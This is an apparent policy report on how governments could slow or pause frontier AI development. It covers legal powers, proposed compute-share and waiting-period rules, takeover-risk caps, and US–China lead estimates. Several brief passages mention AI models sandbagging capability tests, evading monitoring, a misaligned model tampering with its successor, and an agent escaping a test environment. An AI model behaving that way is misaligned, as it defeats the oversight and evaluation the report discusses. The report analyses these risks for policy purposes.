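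These powers are clearer than anything the US government used in June, but they too depend on a model reaching the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on sale or into service. Developers of the largest models must notify the Commission when training passes 10^25 FLOP, or when they know that it will, so the Commission may learn of a project early, but it could not order an American company to stop training in Texas. A company could also keep its best model out of Europe and continue using it for research at home. The threat of losing European customers might make developers more careful, but it would not force them to stop.

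### American states

The state laws give officials even less power to intervene. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

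None of these duties gives a government the power to stop a project. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state later adopted a version much closer to California's disclosure rules. California's law can indirectly discourage a large developer from continuing a project, because breaking its own published framework carries a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A company that promised in its framework to stop training under certain conditions could be fined for continuing, though the fine is small compared with the cost of a leading model.

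The federal government has also tried to weaken state AI laws. In an executive order, Trump told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws by March 2026 for possible legal challenge. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* describes California's laws as likely targets.

### China

China's published rules also focus on the release of AI services to the public. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public a service that could influence public opinion. Regulators can inspect a service, demand an explanation of its training data and order its suspension. The measures exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so they do not require permission to train a frontier model.

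Chinese authorities can go well beyond these rules. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. The following summer they had the ride-hailing company Didi removed from app stores while they investigated its handling of data, and later fined it about 8 billion yuan. In 2025 the internet regulator told large technology firms to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, according to the *Financial Times*. Such instructions directly affect how much compute is available for training.

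A Chinese company would have little hope of overturning such an order in court, because the courts answer to the Communist Party. Beijing could therefore probably stop a domestic project faster than Washington could, and with less legal risk. These cases are evidence that the government can make its largest companies obey. But they concerned finance, data and reliance on foreign chips, so they provide little evidence of whether it would halt valuable AI research on safety grounds.

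### A research pause that did happen

The United States has paused a dangerous line of research before. In 2011 two teams of scientists reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Experiments that give a virus new abilities are called gain-of-function research. Supporters hoped this research would help them recognise the next pandemic, but opponents feared it could start one. The danger became harder to dismiss in 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, one of which may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax.

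On October 17, 2014, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air among mammals. It asked scientists with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily. This required no new law because the government was only deciding what to pay for.

The pause halted 21 projects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, later let ten of them resume, including work on MERS. The pause did not bind private laboratories or foreign ones with other sources of money, and it left out every other family of viruses. Its wording also left room for judgement. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover experiments on hybrid bat coronaviruses by the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance and the Wuhan Institute of Virology. It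 required the researchers to stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus.

The pause was to continue until a new policy was ready. Officials used the time to commission a study of the risks and benefits and to write new rules. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after three years, and a panel began to review each of the riskiest proposals before the government funded it.

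A government could copy that last feature for AI by ending a pause when a set of safety rules is finished rather than on a set date. But Washington could not stop a training run by withholding grants, because private investors pay for most frontier AI, whereas public money paid for much of the virus research. It could attach conditions to its contracts with AI companies, which Bullock and colleagues consider reasonably likely, but a company could escape them by giving up the contracts.

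## How could a government slow its own companies?

A government with clear legal authority would still have to decide what to limit. It could base a limit on the number of chips, the age of a model or experts' judgment of how dangerous a project looks, and each choice would slow development at a different stage. *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options in August 2026, shortly after employees of the leading companies published their letter. The AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, had spent most of a week on the ideas and called them tentative. It proposed that the government start with the simplest rule and replace it with better ones as it learned how to run them. All four rules rely mainly on embedded auditors.

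### Stopping all improvement for a time

The simplest rule bars a company from improving its frontier models, including those it uses only in-house. Officials could enforce this by requiring the company to use its compute only for inference for outside customers. The company could still sell access to its existing models, but any chips its customers didn't need would have to sit idle. Auditors would check that the customers were real. Any training run would be a breach, so auditors would rarely have to judge what a piece of work was for.

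A company could prepare for the stop by generating and stockpiling training data. Its engineers could also keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. Apart from these two exceptions, the rule is fully effective from its first day, whatever stage the technology has reached.

A full stop also halts safety research that needs a lot of compute, which is one of the main purposes of a pause. The forecasters would like to exempt this research, but auditors would then have to distinguish it from work that makes models more capable. The forecasters therefore treat the full stop as temporary, until officials can introduce a rule under which training can resume. They would skip the full stop if dangerous capabilities still seemed far enough away.

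### Fixing how companies divide their compute

A milder rule would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for building better models, or about 85,000 of OpenAI's roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

Auditors would check how each company used its chips. But a company could sell access to a friendly firm, which would use the model to produce training data and sell the data back. The compute used to produce that data would count toward the customer share. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on records of their customers' use. It thinks that staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to enforce the split if penalties were sufficiently harsh.

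The safety share is harder to police, because much research makes a model both safer and more capable, and the company understands its own work better than any regulator. The proposed remedy is to make companies publish their safety work, so that a company that used its safety compute to improve capabilities would fund the research alone and hand the results to its competitors. But a company that must publish its code will hesitate to run safety experiments on its best production systems, which most need study. The forecasters suggest starting at 5%, letting companies withhold some code with an auditor's approval, and raising the share to 25% once the published work seems to be helping safety much more than capability. They still assume that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as a further 5% of compute would.

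The government would check whether the shares were working by measuring the models' abilities, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A company might train its models to do badly on these tests. Auditors could then train a model further on AI research tasks to bring out hidden abilities, and have other AIs search the company's work for signs of cheating.

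A rule that cuts the speed of research by a fixed share adds most of its delay early on. If a rule halves the speed, a step that would have taken a year takes two, so the rule adds a year. Late in an intelligence explosion, a similar step might take a week, and the same rule would add only another week. The forecasters think more of the delay should come later, because that period is more dangerous and researchers would by then have more capable AI to help them with safety.

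### Keeping the newest models out of research

Another rule would make companies wait nine months after a model finishes training before using it to conduct or assist AI research. The forecasters would adopt either this rule or the fixed shares for customers, though they would consider combining this rule with a minimum for published safety research.

When progress is slow, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as the latest one, but during an intelligence explosion it would be far behind. If automated research adds little speed, which Fist, Khan and colleagues consider possible in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, companies will lose little by working with older models. People who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming therefore have less reason to oppose this rule than the others. The rule would also give the public a chance to use a model before its developer used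 it for research, and would make a misaligned model wait before it could tamper with its successor, as Agent-4 tries to do in *AI 2027*.

Auditors would need to know a model's age and how the company was using it. To check its age, annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that the developer file a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights, with an auditor. For a fixed number of days, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. If the developer substituted a newer version, the fingerprint would no longer match. In an emergency, the auditor could lift this restriction early for a specific version, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

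It is harder to check what a company uses a model for. Auditors would have to judge from the model's activity whether it counted as AI research. If the rule exempted safety work, a company could also disguise capability research as safety work. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing newer models to do safety research only within the published share.

### Capping the risk itself

The last option is to limit the danger directly, since speed matters here only because of the danger it brings. Several outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average their estimates, giving each assessor the same weight for every company, and forbid any company's average to exceed a set limit. A company with strong evidence that its next model was safe could move quickly. A company with a high average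 could lower it by withdrawing a suspect model, paying for closer monitoring or choosing a safer design that needed ten times the compute.

The AI Futures Project gives an example, with numbers it considers highly uncertain. At full speed, 18 months pass between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The chance of a takeover is 75% at full speed and about 40% with a cap, if the United States is to stay ahead of China. Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries the same independent risk, p, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − p)^54. This has to equal 60%, so

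p = 1 − 0.6^(1/54) ≈ 0.0094.

The cap would therefore allow each company a risk of about 0.9% a month, which the forecasters round to 1%. The same calculation for a 75% total gives 2.5% a month, so companies would have to cut their monthly risk by more than half.

A slowdown is likely to lengthen the period, so a monthly cap controls the total risk only if officials tighten it as the period grows. With the cap still at 0.94%, three companies would run a total risk of 64% over 36 months. After about 49 months the total would reach 75%, the same as at full speed. To keep it at 40% over 36 months, the government would have to halve the cap to about 0.47%. The forecasters also expect the early months to be safer than the later ones, and would set the maximum above the average to allow for this.

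They also compare their figure with aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows a "catastrophic failure condition" at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour. A 0.94% risk of permanently losing human control, spread evenly over a month, is about 13 in a million per hour, or some 13,000 times the aviation limit. The forecasters call their own threshold "enormously high" but think companies might still find it extremely difficult to meet, because each training run could produce a model more capable than anyone expected.

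A risk cap slows companies most when the assessors are most worried, which should be late in the process. This depends on assessors who are competent and can resist sustained pressure from companies. The public risk reports of 2026 didn't quantify the danger, so assessors would have almost nothing to build on. A government could also press assessors to punish a company it disliked, and the bias would be hard to prove. Fixed compute shares are cruder, but they apply equally to every company and breaches are easier to prove.

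In August the forecasters thought a risk cap would be the best system if a government could run it well. By December they preferred to limit research compute for now, as Lifland (2026) explained for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. If he is right, the 0.9% figure is useful for showing how much danger a plan accepts, but an inspector could not yet enforce it as a limit.

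### Amodei's speed limit

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive published his own outline for a US law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes five principles for legislation:

- Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
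- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test the models.
- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit applies to the use of new models in AI research.
- The government can block the training or deployment of a model that passes certain capability thresholds if safety and security haven't kept up.

The last of these would supply the power over internal training that existing US law doesn't clearly give. Amodei wants a defined administrative process, so that officials could not make arbitrary decisions in secret. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they complied with the law. Unlike David Sacks, he thinks AI needs both regulation and liability.

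The speed limit is similar to the nine-month rule, but the wait is much shorter. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants a line somewhere between today's practice, in which AI already helps with much routine engineering, and a future in which models build their successors without any human understanding.

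Lifland estimates that a wait of this length, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach a similar estimate for superintelligence, but they used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from an independent model. They explain that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. A wait of 60 to 90 days would therefore provide only part of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in his September essay.

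### OpenAI's capability limits

OpenAI has proposed limiting how capable models may become, however fast companies get there. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want laboratories to agree on a series of limits. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that keeping people in control is the reason both to build AI and to limit it.

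They suggest using perplexity as the yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word fragment. Its loss is lower when it gives a higher probability to the fragment that follows, and perplexity is the same measure on another scale. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments.

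OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. Their loss on this test fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The measure is practical because it is taken before post-training and OpenAI has tracked it since at least 2019. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, who proposed the measure, acknowledged that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. He considered shared standards urgent enough to justify that.

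Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a better (lower) loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but a worse capability score, 137 against 149, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a report on a Japanese news site.

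Kaplan also warned that developers could shift the figure by changing how they train a model or format the test. And if a limit applied to loss alone, companies would put more of their effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Each laboratory currently measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies are improving but can't tell which is ahead. Kaplan would add measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

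Evidence from open-weight models supports his main objection. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared reasoning models with the same underlying perplexity. Their capabilities still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies would have a reason to work harder on everything the cap didn't cover.

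Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Pachocki proposed that companies stay below the first limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reached a definite milestone. Better monitoring is worth waiting for, but without an outside inspector each company would decide for itself when it had reached the milestone.

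### Why a six-week delay might buy only days

Companies have begun to try some of these ideas themselves. OpenAI says that in September, after an AI agent had escaped from a test environment, it paused the training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted that delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects such as alignment.

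Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because pretraining is only one part of development. While it waits, Anthropic can keep improving its existing models and testing ideas for the next one, using AI to do both. The January run can then use whatever its researchers have learned since November. The company loses some weeks of help from a stronger model, but most of the work that leads to dangerous capabilities continues.

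*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay can erase much of a company's lead while hardly changing when the industry reaches a dangerous level. It also helps if Anthropic uses the time to make its weights harder to steal.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model may be used for research could have more effect, though it sounds smaller, because it applies again with each new model. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of most white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström assumes six more generations of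 models before AI reaches a critical level. Six waits would then cause a delay of at most 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because research would continue during each wait.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much a voluntary delay changes. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a model and would have spent the weeks of delay on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose that deception. Better figures would help settle this. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a first snapshot of how the company divides its compute, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well it oversees its agents. Embedded evaluators are supposed to monitor such figures in future.

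### A bill that would make pacing compulsory

On December 8, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would go well beyond the state's existing disclosure rules. From April 1, 2027, it would cap the share of compute that the largest developers may use for frontier research and make them wait before using new models for that research. The bill does not yet specify the cap or the length of the wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. On a quite optimistic estimate, they think it might gain a year or so, because a compute cap works immediately and a wait works best once AI has automated research.

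They also found several ways around it. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Algorithms are improving so quickly that a new model just below that line could probably outperform the older, larger models a company could use after waiting several months. A company could therefore comply with the wait and still automate its research. It could also choose whichever method of counting operations made its research share look smallest, or leave the research to a start-up and later benefit from the results.

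Companies would report how they used their compute, but independent checks of those reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap took effect. Fines could reach $1 million or a still unspecified percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, per violation per day. A fine of $1 million a day might not deter a company that expected to win the race. The timetable is also a problem, because Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for AI that fully automates AI research is May 2027, a month after the cap would start.

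### Who bears the cost

Companies would bear the cost first, though some rules would cost them much less than others. A company that must use 70% of its chips to serve customers still earns money from those chips if it can find enough customers, whereas chips left unused under a full stop earn nothing. Investors did not seem to think Anthropic's voluntary measures were expensive. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. That is weak evidence about a compulsory rule, which could last far longer and cut research much more deeply.

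Customers might gain at first, as companies moved chips from research to running existing models, but they would wait longer for better models. Patients would also wait longer for any treatments those models might have helped to find. Fixed compute shares would sacrifice many of these early benefits because they delay models most when the models are least dangerous. The nine-month rule would preserve more of them, and a well-run risk cap could preserve still more if assessors could tell which models were safe.

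A rule that covered all the leading companies would remove much of the disadvantage a company faces when it slows down alone. Developers outside the rule would still have an advantage, whether they are start-ups too small for the rule to cover or companies in another country.

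## How long could one country slow down alone?

A US law could bind every American developer and still leave Chinese companies free to continue. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its competitive edge over China, according to Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Supporters of this view argue that America leads by only a few months, so China would soon overtake it if only American developers slowed down. China would then stay ahead, they say, because AI increasingly helps to build better AI, and that would be dangerous for everyone else. The American lead is short, but the rest of the argument is less well supported.

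### The gap between models

Epoch AI made the most systematic estimate, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that American companies had built every model at the frontier since 2023 and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. The AI Futures Project puts the current lead at about four to eight months. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, said in October that it was about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Dan Wang estimated six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November.

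Such figures are only approximate, because companies release models at intervals and two models rarely have the same score. Suppose a Chinese model scores 145 today, an American model scored 143 eight months ago, and its successor scored 147 five months ago. The lag is somewhere between the eight months given by the older American model and the five given by the newer one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth curve to each country's scores and measure the distance between the curves. All these methods depend on published results, so they miss whatever companies in either country are using only in-house.

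The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

Some reports make the race sound closer still. Caixin Global (2026) reported near parity in model performance in April, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. These reports do not necessarily contradict the estimates in months, because a small difference in scores can take months to close. Epoch AI's four-month gap for open-weight models, for example, was 8 points on an index where GPT-5.2 scores about 152, or roughly 5%.

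For most of this period the gap was shrinking. According to NDTV, Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. But in late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that new American restrictions might push Chinese developers up to nine months behind.

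### The gap in computing power

America's lead in compute is much larger. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much heat the buildings could shed, and so how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts, and three of them appeared to be running.

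Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales, and an assumed four months between sale and installation, to estimate that the site probably held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C does about three quarters of the work of an Nvidia H100, so the site has roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and even the upper end of the interval is only about an eighth.

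One site is weak evidence about a whole country, but national estimates also put the United States well ahead. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates about nine times as much. China cannot quickly close the gap with domestically made chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, because its chips are weaker and it makes fewer of them. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

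Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 capacity alone is about twelve times Horinger's, so a count of chips on Chinese soil would greatly understate what Chinese developers can use. Smuggling adds to the supply. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, trade data suggest that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia.

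Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, argues that America's real advantage is compute, because it would outlast a research lead of a few months. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Extra compute brings diminishing returns, since researchers cannot run every experiment at once, so Parrack estimates that with equally capable models the American laboratory would do research only about 1.9 times as fast. But it could match its rival's speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security or customers.

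This allows a moderate slowdown, but not every plan that Americans have proposed. If a rule left the American laboratory only 5% of its compute for improving models, a rival that spent even a fifth of its own compute on that work would be using more, and the American laboratory would lose ground. Parrack also considers whether China might pool its compute in a single national project while American companies kept theirs separate. That could eliminate much of any one American laboratory's advantage.

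### Why a six-month lead could last a year

A six-month gap means the follower is now roughly where the leader was six months ago. If the leader stopped and the follower kept its present pace, the gap would close in six months. But the follower's pace depends partly on the leader. Chinese companies distil American models and adopt algorithms that Americans discovered. If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese companies would have nothing better to distil and fewer new methods to copy.

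For this reason the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. This is the forecasters' judgement, not a measurement, but simple arithmetic shows what it implies. Suppose the lead is *L* months, and let *c* and *s* be the Chinese and American rates of progress, as shares of America's present rate. The gap closes by *c* − *s* months every month, so the lead lasts *L* / (*c* − *s*) months. In a complete halt, *s* is zero:

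| Present lead | China keeps pace (*c* = 1) | China slows to two thirds | China slows to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months |

If America halted, a six-month lead would last a year only if Chinese progress slowed by half, and a four-month lead only if it slowed by two thirds. By the same formula, America would lose its lead more slowly by slowing down than by halting. If China slowed to half speed and America to a quarter, a six-month lead would last two years. If both slowed to half speed, the lead would not shrink.

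The pace at which Chinese companies caught up would vary during a halt. American companies would probably still sell access to their existing models, and Chinese companies could go on distilling them. The Chinese companies might therefore get close to the frontier quickly and then slow down, because passing it would take research of their own. That would favour a country that wanted to pause without being overtaken, but it would have little warning if its rivals needed less help from American models than expected.

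### How much do Chinese developers depend on American models?

In July, Anthropic told Washington that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, and asked for tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic can see suspicious use of its own models, but it also competes with the companies it accuses.

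Events in November may provide a better test. Chinese developers had relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented just outside China, and the outputs of American models. That month the US government and American laboratories acted against all three, and Parekh expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to nine. If it does, that will be good evidence that China depends on American technology, but it will not show how much of that dependence is on distillation, because chips also became harder to get. If the restrictions hold, a later American pause would slow China less than the AI Futures Project assumed in August, because China would already have lost some of the help that a pause takes away. The United States would have a longer lead when the pause began, but pausing would extend each month of that lead by less.

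### Theft, and the case for spending time on security

A follower that steals a model's weights doesn't have to catch up. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight, and argues that, without help, the leading laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a state. The AI Futures Project agrees that their security falls far short of what that would require.

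Slowing down could lengthen the lead when it matters most. Suppose an American company is six months ahead and builds a dangerous model at full speed, but China steals the weights a week later, leaving the company with almost no lead. If the company had first spent three months on security and prevented the theft, it would still have been three months ahead. This benefit depends on the company using the time for security and on the measures working. Protecting the weights also doesn't prevent distillation, which requires only access to the model's answers.

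Compute gives the United States some protection even if China steals an American model. With nine times as much compute as China, the United States could run about nine times as many copies of that model, whether for research, for business or to defend its networks.

Parrack adds that a steadier pace might delay development less than it seems to. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to forced pauses and a cancelled release, and has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Fewer such setbacks would make up for part of the delay, though hardly all of a year-long slowdown.

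### Would a lost lead be lost for good?

During the Cold War, a country that fell behind in missiles could catch up by building more. Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, argues that AI is different, because a country with better AI can use it to improve faster than its rival ever could. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, uses this argument to oppose any slowdown.

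So far the leader's advantage has not compounded in this way. American companies have had the better models since 2023, and China has stayed within 14 months of them, probably because so many advances leak. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so if China took the lead, American companies could learn from its models even more easily, as long as it kept publishing them. Automated AI research makes Brose's warning more plausible, since a lead of a few months could then mean far more progress than it does now. But his argument is a reason not to be overtaken, and a country can use up part of its lead without being overtaken. The AI Futures Project would have the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. Washington would then need to know how good China's unreleased models were, and to act in time.

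Writers also disagree about how bad a Chinese lead would be. Amodei's September essay, quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), argues that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run the safety risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and that if they escaped those risks, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that a country needs factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers to build drones, however good its model is, and that a lead matters only if it gives one side an ability the other cannot counter. This is a fair objection to treating every benchmark as a matter of national survival, but it is only partly reassuring for Washington, because China is strong in manufacturing and might quickly turn a small AI lead into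 weapons.

### Pause first or negotiate first?

Amodei concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead. In his second essay, he rejects a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He would stop if he no longer believed it could be built safely. Besides pacing development at home, he wants the government to seek an understanding with China while keeping its export controls.

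Amodei's limit would be exact only if China kept the same pace whatever the United States did. If American progress speeds up China's, the United States could delay for longer than its present lead. In September Amodei hoped for an extra year or two to make models safe. A lead of 4 to 8 months covers that only if a slowdown also holds China back considerably or export controls lengthen the lead. His plan also depends on the available time being enough to solve the safety problems.

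Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks one country could not slow down alone for nearly long enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show Beijing that Washington was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, he would go as slowly as the United States could without losing, while also trying to slow China down. The group's position has hardened since August, when some members thought that immediate aggressive pacing would be clearly good and others considered it neutral or only weakly good.

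The AI Futures Project estimates that the talks in its plan would have to succeed, or clearly fail, within about a year. China could drag them out while its companies caught up. The US government would also have to be able to restart the race after telling the public it was too dangerous to continue. If the risk of losing control of AI is as high as the group believes, these gambles may be worth taking. Someone who thinks the risk is modest will think the plan gives away a year's lead for only a chance of a deal.

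A third option, which Marsh calls "burn the lead" in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, is for the United States to build a lead of at least a year and then spend that time using AI to solve the safety problems. This would not require a treaty, but the lead would have to be longer than most current estimates allow. The plan could also involve sabotaging Chinese projects, and Marsh fears that China would escalate in response, possibly to war.

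It is uncertain whether a pause would work as a signal. Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown also asked Washington to deny China advanced chips and the machines to make them. China's commerce ministry condemned the essay, a reaction Stan (2026) covers in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Chinese experts quoted by Qi thought the American supporters and opponents of a slowdown shared the aim of containing China. A real halt would be harder to dismiss, because it would cost American companies money and use up their lead. But if the export controls stayed in place, Beijing could still see it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual one.

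## What can outside scientific advisers contribute?

A government that wants to slow its AI companies, or to negotiate with China about doing so, first needs to know how dangerous current models are. The companies know the most about this, but they profit from continuing development. Outside scientists could warn a government that danger is near, judge whether a particular project is safe enough to continue, or give rival governments an account of the facts that both accept. An early warning can rest on incomplete evidence. To judge a project, scientists need access to the company's internal information. A shared account is useful only if both governments trust the people who wrote it. Scientists tried all three during the early nuclear arms race, with mixed results.

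### The hydrogen bomb, 1949

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, earlier than most American officials had expected. Some physicists and members of Congress wanted to respond with a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the US nuclear programme, asked its General Advisory Committee for advice. Few advisers have been in a stronger position. Congress had created the committee, the president had appointed its nine members, and they had access to the relevant secrets. Its chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

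The eight members who met at the end of October all advised against a crash programme, even though they gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the United States should never build it, because a bomb with no upper limit on its power might become a weapon of genocide. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They argued that the United States could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, and already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate.

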